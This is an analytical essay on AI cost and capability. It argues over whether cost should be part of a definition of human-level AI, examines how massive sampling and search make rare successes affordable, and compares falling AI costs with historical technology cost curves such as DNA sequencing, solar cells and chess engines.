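Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's description of "powerful AI", which includes the millions of fast copies that Amodei expects. This implies that the AI is fairly cheap to run. If the computers that trained a model could run only a thousand copies of it, the model wouldn't fit the description, however capable it was.

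### Reasons to include cost

Cost largely determines how AI affects the economy. Morris and colleagues expect job losses once AI reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, as more industries find that machines can substitute for labour. But to decide whether to make the substitution, employers need to know what the AI costs as well as how well it performs. If an AI at that level costs $6,000 an hour, it won't replace many engineers who cost $120 an hour.

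Without any limit on spending, a definition would also admit systems that succeed by brute force. ARC Prize notes that simple enumeration scored up to 50% on the original ARC puzzles years before GPT-4o scored 5%. After testing o3-preview, the foundation began requiring efficiency figures alongside scores, starting with cost. Burnell and colleagues' proposal also leaves room for brute force, because they would test a whole system, including the software around the model, which could make a thousand attempts at every question. They want people and AI to have the same instructions and tools, but they don't mention equal spending.

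Brute-force search is a good reason to include some cost limit in the definition, but the limit could be much higher than a person's wage. Brute-force search gets expensive so quickly that even a very generous limit would exclude most of it. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible answers, and trying them all would cost $100 billion even at a billion answers per dollar.

### Reasons to leave it out

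An AI can be dangerous well before it is affordable for ordinary work. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", which can create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither definition mentions cost, and either kind of system could arrive before AGI. Suppose an attack would take experts 2,000 hours at $120 an hour. An AI that cost 50 times as much would carry it out for $12 million. That markup would make the AI far too expensive for routine programming, but a government could easily afford the attack.

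Human-level AI would be scientifically significant however much it cost to run, because it would show that a computer can do what a human mind does. Burnell and colleagues describe a system with all human cognitive abilities as a historic and philosophical milestone.

A wage is also an awkward standard because wages vary. An AI that costs $30 an hour is cheaper than an engineer who earns $120 an hour in one country and twice as expensive as an engineer who earns $15 in another. If AI costs fell tenfold a year, the system would count as human-level about 11 months later in the country with lower wages. Wages could also fall as AI competes for work, so a system could stop counting as human-level without getting worse.

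Prices depend on markets as well as technology. A company without rivals can charge far more than its costs, and any provider can raise the price of an unchanged model. Sometimes the price is only a guess, as it was for o3-preview.

These are good reasons to keep cost out of the definition of "human-level", though not to stop measuring it. A cost condition would also make it impossible to ask whether the first human-level AI will be expensive.

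### Money, energy and experience

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The ARC-AGI-3 score measures this efficiency in actions rather than money, so it does not limit cost. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on almost every level, yet a full run cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Comparing energy use can give a different result from comparing pay. ARC Prize paid people about $5 for each of the original puzzles, but estimates that they used only a few cents' worth of energy per puzzle. An AI that cost $5 per puzzle would match a person's pay but might use far more energy. By July 2026, DeepSeek's small model cost two cents per puzzle, including chips and electricity, so it may have matched people on energy too.

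AI systems may also need far more data than people do to learn. GPT-3's training text, about 300 billion tokens, would take a person roughly 950 years to read at ten tokens a second without sleeping. A model can therefore master a new game in fewer moves than a person, but after far more preparation than any person could have. Whether it learns as efficiently as a person depends on whether that preparation counts, though evolution arguably prepared people too.

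Needing a lot of training data adds little to the cost of each task, since the developer pays for training once. Being unable to learn on the job can add much more. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. They note that users compensate by putting huge amounts of material, such as an entire codebase, into the model's input, which takes a lot of computation. A person who already knew the codebase wouldn't need to reread it for each task.

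### One system, several dates

Whether a system counts as human-level AI can depend on the definition, even when cost is ignored. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on human mental abilities or efficient learning. Under economic definitions, it couldn't be judged without evidence that AI could replace workers. Aguilera Briones was the only person who chose and scored the definitions, so other researchers might score them differently.

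Including cost in the definition creates further disagreement about when human-level AI arrives. Suppose that in January 2030 a company demonstrates an AI that does all intellectual work slightly better than experts but costs 50 times what they are paid. The table shows when it would meet each definition, ignoring physical work, if its cost then fell tenfold or fivefold a year.

| Definition | Cost relative to an expert | Date at a tenfold yearly fall | Date at a fivefold yearly fall |
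|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | Any | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| High-level machine intelligence, as in the surveys since 2017 | Less than 1 | September 2031 | June 2032 |
| Superhuman coder | 1/30 | March 2033 | July 2034 |

The last row uses Lifland and Jurkovic's simplified version of their definition, which requires the AI to be 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster than the best human researchers. The row assumes that the AI is fast enough by then. OpenAI's charter could give either of the first two dates, depending on whether "outperform" means doing better work or winning the work from people. We can't date ARC Prize's definition from this information, because it depends on how the system learns.

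A difference of a year or two hardly matters when forecasts are decades apart. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Both definitions require machines to be cheaper than people, so cost can't explain the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. Respondents may have reacted differently to questions about "tasks" and "occupations", or some may have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites the survey's sensitivity to wording as a reason to doubt that most experts have thought much about such forecasts.

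The same survey asked about 39 tasks with no cost condition. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, within a year, build an AI to do it. Respondents therefore estimated when AI could write a high-quality machine-learning paper at any price, but when it could automate an AI researcher's job for less than the researcher costs. The time between those two dates can't show how much harder the whole job is than the paper, because only the job had to meet a cost condition.

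A cost condition can determine whether a short-range forecast comes true. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. It describes this AI both as better than top experts at virtually all tasks and as able to automate all white-collar work. A system that appeared in December 2027 at 50 times an expert's pay would fit the first description. If automating work means doing it at a competitive price, the system wouldn't fit the second until about August 2029, even if its cost fell tenfold a year.

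### Reporting ability and cost separately

Forecasters could avoid much of this confusion by giving one date for when AI has the ability and another for when it becomes as cheap as a person. Lifland and Jurkovic do something similar, estimating first when AI will be able to do the necessary coding at human cost and speed, then how much longer it will take to become 30 times cheaper and faster. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median for the second step was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was six, while outside forecasters gave 13.5.

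Separate estimates make the assumptions easier to check. A 30-fold fall in cost over 6.9 months is about 370-fold a year, far above most measured rates. The outside forecasters' 13.5 months implies about 21-fold a year. At tenfold a year, the step would take almost 18 months. Lifland's 80% interval, from one month to 48, includes all three times. But someone who saw only one date for the superhuman coder couldn't tell that it depended on such a fast fall in cost.

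A forecast of when AI will first reach human-level ability still needs a spending limit, because a larger budget can bring the date forward. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively puts the 50% time horizon for a class of easily checked programming tasks at between a month and several years, assuming the AI's budget is roughly what a person would cost. Forecasters could give one date for that budget and another for a hundred times human cost. They would also need to fix the human wage in dollars, so that later changes in pay didn't move the dates.

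Anyone who includes cost in the definition would have to specify how to combine the costs of different tasks in a whole job. Suppose a job has 100 tasks that each take a person the same time, and an AI does 99 of them at 3% of human cost and one at 50 times human cost. Using the AI for the entire job would cost 53% of the person's pay, while leaving the expensive task to a person would bring the total to 4%. The AI still wouldn't meet the survey definition, which requires machines to be cheaper at every task.

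## What success through massive sampling and search shows

A bigger budget can buy an ability early by paying for many attempts, because a model that nearly always fails at a problem may still solve it occasionally. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt costs 3% of what a person would be paid for the job, a success costs about 30 times the person's pay. That cost will fall quickly if later models succeed more often, but slowly if the success was a fluke or the problem needs a long search no matter who tackles it. The puzzles that o3-preview attempted 1,024 times each could be solved for two cents apiece 19 months later, but the cost of other abilities that depend on search may not fall as quickly.

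### From one attempt to thousands

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.1% of success, a single attempt almost certainly fails, but 1,000 attempts have a 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63% chance of including a success. Getting to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k, and its average over a set of problems is the model's coverage.

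In practice, models do worse than the formula predicts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that coverage is lower when attempts are correlated, as they are when a model keeps making the same mistake. Problems also differ in difficulty. If half the problems have *p* = 10% and the other half have *p* = 0.01%, 50 attempts solve nearly all of the first half, but it takes 10,000 attempts to solve 63% of the second, and no number of attempts solves a problem with *p* = 0. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when a set contains enough very hard problems, the unsolved share shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, *k*^(−*α*). If *α* is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

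In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automatic tests, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

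Later models show the diminishing returns more clearly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of 290 hard mathematics problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. The first doubling of runs added 5.4 percentage points, while the last added 1.5. The last 16 runs solved only four more problems in 4,640 attempts, or one per 1,160 attempts, compared with one per 3.4 attempts in the first run. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none.

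### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. To use the right answer, someone or something has to pick it out from the other attempts. Majority voting picks the most common answer. Another method has a trained model score the answers and picks the one with the highest score. Automatic tests can check programs, and a proof checker can check formal proofs.

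Majority voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a thousand attempts is almost always wrong. When Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model a set of mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. The best score from voting or a trained scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods rarely picked out the additional right answers.

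Finding rare successes also requires a very accurate verifier. Suppose *p* is 0.1% and the verifier accepts every right answer, but also 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about ten wrong answers for each right one, so an accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. If checking an accepted answer takes an engineer a tenth as long as doing the task, finding a right one takes about 11 checks and costs slightly more than having the engineer do the task. Without a verifier, the engineer would have to check about a thousand attempts, at 100 times the cost of doing the task.

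Automatic tests make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. Of 122 competitive programming problems, 35 had tests that rejected some solutions known to be correct.

Proof checkers are much more reliable. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 open mathematics problems written in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. AI systems must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, so the results show what a given amount of search can achieve without anyone reading the failed attempts.

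Feedback from a verifier can also guide the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model then tries to improve some of the better ones. The model can also write a search program, which then runs cheaply without calling the model again.

### How search becomes training data

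Board games provide the best evidence that search using a lot of computation can lead to abilities that need little computation to run. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. It used tree search, in which a program examines possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, and spends most of its time on the branches that look best. AlphaGo Zero's neural network gave each move a probability and estimated who would win. Guided by these estimates, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move in its first training run, and usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone.

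AlphaGo Zero played against itself and trained the network that guided its search to predict the winner of each game and the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without any search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in October 2015, was rated 3,144 using search on 176 graphics chips. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four, so AlphaGo Zero's network, without looking ahead, would have won about three games in eight against AlphaGo Fan. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and ran on four of Google's own AI chips. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the efficiency gains to both better hardware and better algorithms.

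Much of the computation used for search had moved from playing to training. In a shorter, three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. At 200 moves per game and about 1,600 simulations per move, that comes to about 1.6 trillion simulations.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the method to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero didn't necessarily use less computation, though, because its network did far more work on each position. DeepMind researchers later trained a network to imitate a strong chess engine, as described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). According to *Mastering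 Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), that network played at grandmaster strength without any search.

Language models can learn from their own searches too. Chollet and colleagues describe SOAR, which searches for programs that solve ARC puzzles and then trains its language model on records of those searches. This improved the performance of open-source methods on the original puzzles by up to 52%. SOAR can test its programs on the example pairs in each puzzle, just as a Go program can use the rules to determine who won. Training on search results is much harder in fields where it is hard to tell a good result from a bad one.

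### How much training replaces how much search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models and varied how much they searched during play. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one position per move. Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training. On reflection, Jones thought the difference was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

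Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated the same trade for a wider range of AI systems in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can save about a factor of ten in either training or inference compute, in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. For tasks whose solutions are easy to verify, they thought a millionfold increase in inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* notes that the trade usually works only over a few factors of ten, with diminishing returns beyond that.

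More recent models fit the estimate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models on the science test GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. The cost rises by less than 14 times if the model with less training is also smaller.

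These rates give a rough idea of how long it would take for training to replace a large search. In his essay for Forethought, Ord reads the evidence as showing that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. An ability that takes a thousand times the normal inference would then need 32 to 1,000 times more pre-training to work without the extra search. If training computation grew fourfold a year, that increase would take two and a half to five years. Better algorithms and training on the successful attempts would shorten this time. The estimate assumes that the same trade-off holds over the whole range, which is doubtful for problems whose solutions are hard to verify.

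### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to make a language model's rare successes common. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does anything more. They compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after this training.

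The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an original model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. During another training run, the success rate for single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. The original models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, and loses some of the rarest ones.

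This result is partly good news for the cost of AI, though many people read it as disappointing. Training let the models solve in one attempt some problems that had previously taken many. But much of the original model's ability still took many attempts to use, so it remained expensive. In a comparison of six training methods, the trained models' single-attempt scores were still more than 40 percentage points below the original model's score with 256 attempts.

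*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training gets stuck when all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, because there is no success to reinforce. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems just beyond its reach. The paper argues that getting past this point requires some external structure, which a curriculum can provide. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also credits reinforcement learning with something new, which its subtitle calls "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". Epoch AI goes further and maintains that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do many of METR's tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

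Task length may explain much of the disagreement. In a footnote to its FrontierMath analysis, Epoch AI imagines a ten-step problem on which a model gets each step right half the time, so that it solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts. If training raised its success on each step to 90%, it would solve the problem 35% of the time, and the gain would look like better reliability. On a 100-step task, a model that got each step right half the time would practically never finish, while one with 99% reliability per step would finish 37% of the time. That gain would look like a new ability, even though the model had only become more reliable at steps it could already do. Yue and colleagues mostly tested short problems, so their results don't rule out such gains on long tasks.

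Models can also learn from other models. Yue and colleagues tested a small model that had been trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts tested. A solution that one model finds through extensive search can therefore become one that another model produces with little compute, even if the second model would almost never have found it alone.

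### Telling a signal from a fluke

The most direct evidence of whether a high price will last is how *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, changes from one model to the next on the same problem. If *p* rises from 0.1% to 1% to 10%, the expected number of attempts falls from 1,000 to 100 to ten, and an affordable version is probably close. If it stays at 0.1%, the high price may last. Brown and colleagues plotted coverage, the share of problems solved, against the number of attempts. They found that the curves for models from the same family had similar shapes, and that stronger models needed proportionally fewer attempts to reach any given coverage. If each generation needed a fifth as many attempts as the one before, an ability that took 1,000 attempts would take fewer than two after four generations.

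Very small values of *p* are hard to measure. GPT-5 failed all 132 attempts at each of Epoch AI's ten problems, which is consistent with a success rate of up to about 2% on any one of them. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more problems doesn't solve this. If a test makes only *n* attempts at each problem, the results don't determine how many problems the model would solve with more attempts, unless we make further assumptions about the range of difficulty.

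Researchers can also check whether a new model solves the problems that earlier ones solved occasionally. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* provides such a test on 48 very hard problems. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, earlier models had between them solved 13 of these at least once. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, but only four of the other 35. Earlier successes were therefore a good predictor of which problems the next model would solve, though perhaps only because those problems were easier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original set of 290 problems, more than GPT-5 had managed in 32 runs combined. A run of a Pro model may use a lot of computation, so the cost may have fallen less than the number of attempts.

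The failures are harder to interpret. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time would solve less than 70% of those problems even with many more runs, after allowing for errors in 10% of the problems. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Digital Applied (2026), citing a secondary leaderboard, reports that the best models score about 87% on the corrected version. Errors in the benchmark probably accounted for some of the apparent limit on what search could achieve.

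Reading a model's successful attempts helps to rule out luck. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, but many of these problems have short answers that a model could guess. On programming problems, where a solution has to pass tests, every Pythia model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training, but lucky guesses on the mathematics problems would also explain the difference. Stronger models' right answers hold up better when their reasoning is checked. Yue and colleagues read the original model's right answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

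Search can also cost less when it is split into parts that can be checked separately. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) studies how models come up with scientific hypotheses, which requires finding a useful idea in earlier work and then combining it with the problem at hand. If each step has a 1% chance of success, a model that must get both right at once needs 10,000 attempts on average. If a verifier could judge each step separately, the model would need about 200, cutting the cost fiftyfold without a better model.

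Some problems need a long search whoever works on them. In Jones's experiments, each one-step increase in the size of the Hex board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Better algorithms may reduce the computation for every board, but larger boards will still need more. Because people also have to search, an AI that makes many attempts doesn't necessarily have a high cost ratio. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), a 2024 system called FunSearch generated two million programs to solve one mathematical problem, at a cost of $800 to $1,400 in computing. That money would pay for 7 to 12 hours of work by an engineer who earns $120 an hour. The paper's own system needed 2,100 model calls to get a top-ranked result on a different problem.

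## Earlier technologies first shown at prohibitive cost

People have often demonstrated a technology years before most buyers could afford it, so history gives a rough idea of how long that gap can last. Most of these technologies weren't competing with a wage, so it is hard to say exactly when they became affordable. It is easier to compare how long each took to become, say, a hundred times cheaper.

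### Genomes, solar cells and chess

Sequencing a human genome means reading the order of about three billion chemical letters of DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the first one, finished in 2003, cost between $500 million and $1 billion. A second would have cost about $50 million at the time. Since 2001, the institute has tracked sequencing costs at the laboratories it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the figures up to 2022.

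| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost at the end | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 1.5-fold |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5.5-fold |
| October 2011 to October 2015 | $7,743 | $1,245 | 1.6-fold |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $562 | 1.1-fold |

The sudden drop began in January 2008, when the laboratories switched to a new generation of machines. Extrapolating the trend would have given wrong forecasts both before and after the drop. The trend up to 2007 pointed to a $1,000 genome in 2028, but the cost first dipped below $1,000 in 2019. The trend of the next four years pointed to a $100 genome in 2014, but in August 2025 the sequencing company Illumina (2025) still put the price at around $200. Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina*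 (2026) reports that in February 2026 a rival announced a machine that could sequence a genome for $100. The cost took about seven years to fall a hundredfold from its 2001 level and two years from its October 2007 level. It has not yet fallen a hundredfold from its October 2011 level.

The series makes sequencing look slightly cheaper than it is. NHGRI explains that the figures since 2008 assume that a laboratory can compare its results with an existing genome, which makes the job easier. They also leave out most of the cost of analysing the data.

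Solar cells took much longer to become affordable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The cost fell 2,330-fold, but only by about 13% a year on average. At that rate, a hundredfold fall takes more than 30 years. Solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958, but solar electricity didn't cost roughly the same as electricity from a planned British nuclear plant until about 2014.

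Chess is a closer parallel to human-level AI because the machine competed directly with a person's thinking. In May 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine examined 200 million positions a second. About four years later, Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, went through the games with the commercial program Fritz on a laptop. In a foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), Kramnik recalls being shocked that Fritz played better than Deep Blue. He also thinks Kasparov was still the stronger player in 1997 and lost through bad luck and nerves, so machines may not have reached champion level until later.

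The first clear win over a reigning world champion on ordinary hardware came in 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). A photograph in Friedel's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (2022) shows the program examining about 9.5 million positions a second on a server, a twentieth of Deep Blue's speed. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a version for handheld devices, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) gives its performance rating as 2938, above any human's rating at the time, though its opponents were much weaker than a world champion. It ran on an HTC phone, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*. The supercomputer's lead over ordinary computers was therefore between four and ten years, and its lead over phones was about 12.

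### Concorde, the Moon and gene therapy

Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003. Its makers built only 20, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time and landed 12 people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Nobody has landed there since. A repeat might cost less today, but nobody has offered a cheap one.

Gene therapies are a more recent example. Zolgensma, a single-dose treatment for a muscle-wasting disease in infants, went on sale in the United States in 2019 at about $2.1 million. Hemgenix, for a form of haemophilia, followed in 2022 at $3.5 million. The two products treat different diseases, so their prices don't form a trend. The prices also reflect what insurers will pay a company with few or no rivals, and could be far above the cost of making a dose.

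The best data on a technology that failed to get cheaper are for nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that the first commercial plant opened in 1956, the same year as their $256 price for solar. While solar became thousands of times cheaper, nuclear electricity generally became two to three times more expensive. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

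### Wright's law and Moore's law

Two simple formulas describe most falls in cost. In 1936, Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that costs depend on how much an industry has produced so far:

cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

Here cumulative output is a multiple of the starting amount. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the cost falls by the same percentage each time. The usual explanation is that people get better at making something as they make more of it.

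Solar panels provide an example. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives a price of $106.09 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed 578,553. Output had grown 1.93 million-fold and the price had fallen 279-fold, so

*b* = log(279) / log(1,930,000) = 0.39

Each doubling therefore cut the price by 1 − 2^(−0.39), or about 24%. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives 20%. The difference compounds over 21 doublings, and a 20% cut each time would have left the 2019 price at about $1.00. Each further 24% cut also takes more production than the last. With *b* at 0.39, another tenfold fall in price would require cumulative output to grow about 370-fold.

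The other formula generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It makes cost fall by a constant factor *r* each year, which is also what the affordability gap formula assumes:

cost after *t* years = first cost / *r*^*t*

A buyer can get a lower price just by waiting if Moore's law holds, whereas under Wright's law the price falls only if somebody keeps producing the technology while it is still expensive.

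Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies. They repeatedly took the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, in which case Wright's law, like Moore's, implies that costs fall by a constant factor each year. If solar output doubles every three years, for instance, a *b* of 0.39 implies a yearly fall of about 9%. Farmer and Lafond measured a fall of about 10% a year since 1980.

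*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one formula overestimated a technology's progress, the other usually did too, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate.

Cost forecasts quickly become less certain the further ahead they look. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to predict that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

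Farmer and Lafond explain why the errors grow. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount each year plus or minus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, and the forecaster also has to estimate the trend from limited data. In the simplest case, the average squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks and *m* is how many yearly changes went into it. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. Detailed AI price data cover only about three years, so in a forecast three years ahead the two terms are equal.

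They tested this on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors were about as large as the theory predicted, once the theory allowed for good and bad years to come in runs. In forecasts of more than 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and formulas predicted. These results therefore give no clear reason to adjust a forecast up or down.

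The rates at which costs fall vary enormously. The table shows how long each technology would take to become a hundred times cheaper at the rate Farmer and Lafond estimate.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Years to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 5.5 |
| Hard disks | −44% | 7.9 |
| Transistors | −39% | 9.2 |
| Solar modules | −10% | 46 |
| Cars (United States) | −8% | 58 |
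| Nuclear electricity | +14% | Never |

Most estimates have the cost of AI falling between fivefold and 13-fold a year, fast enough for a hundredfold fall in under three years. That is faster than the long-run rate for any technology in this data. The nearest precedent is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell 5.5-fold a year from 2007 to 2011. Sequencing kept up that pace for only four years, but four years would be enough to bring an AI that cost 900 times as much as a human down to human cost.

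Fast-improving technologies are also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improves, the more its yearly progress deviates from the trend. A cost that falls fivefold a year is well beyond their data, but if the relationship held, the cost would fall either more than 17-fold or less than 1.4-fold in about one year in three. A buyer who expected to wait three years for an affordable price could easily wait one or six.

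### Where AI fits

Wright's law suggests that Concorde and the Moon landings stayed expensive partly because there were so few of them. Twenty aircraft amount to just over four doublings of output, compared with 21 doublings for solar panels. Even if costs had fallen as much with each doubling as they did for solar panels, the twentieth Concorde would have cost about a third as much as the first, and the sixth Moon landing about half as much.

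Running AI looks much more like making solar panels than like the Apollo program. Providers generate tokens in enormous numbers on mass-produced chips, and they can reuse each improvement in serving them immediately. Training is more like Apollo, since a developer carries out only a few very large runs, but that cost matters less once many customers share it. If a human-level system were too expensive for almost anyone to use, developers would get little practice running it, but it would still benefit from chips and software they improve for cheaper models. Similarly, IBM retired Deep Blue after its match with Kasparov, and champion-level chess still became cheap on computers that people had bought for other purposes.

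Production alone can't explain how quickly AI has become cheaper, though. If output grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world's capacity to run AI agents, costs would fall only 1.8-fold a year with solar's *b*. The rest of the fall has to come from better algorithms, more competition or a faster rate of learning than solar's.

Physical limits also held some technologies back. A supersonic airliner has to overcome much more drag than an ordinary one, and a Moon rocket has to lift the fuel it will burn later. Farmer and Lafond describe a similar limit for coal power. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has not trended downward in 150 years. Power stations already turn about a third of coal's energy into electricity, and even an implausible doubling of that efficiency would only halve the fuel cost.

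AI is probably far from any such limit. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thinking on very little energy, though engineers may not soon learn how to do it with computer chips. Costs that hardly fall could also matter more than the cost of the technology itself, as they did for solar power, where installation and other equipment became cheaper more slowly than the panels. For AI, the equivalent is the time people spend checking its work.

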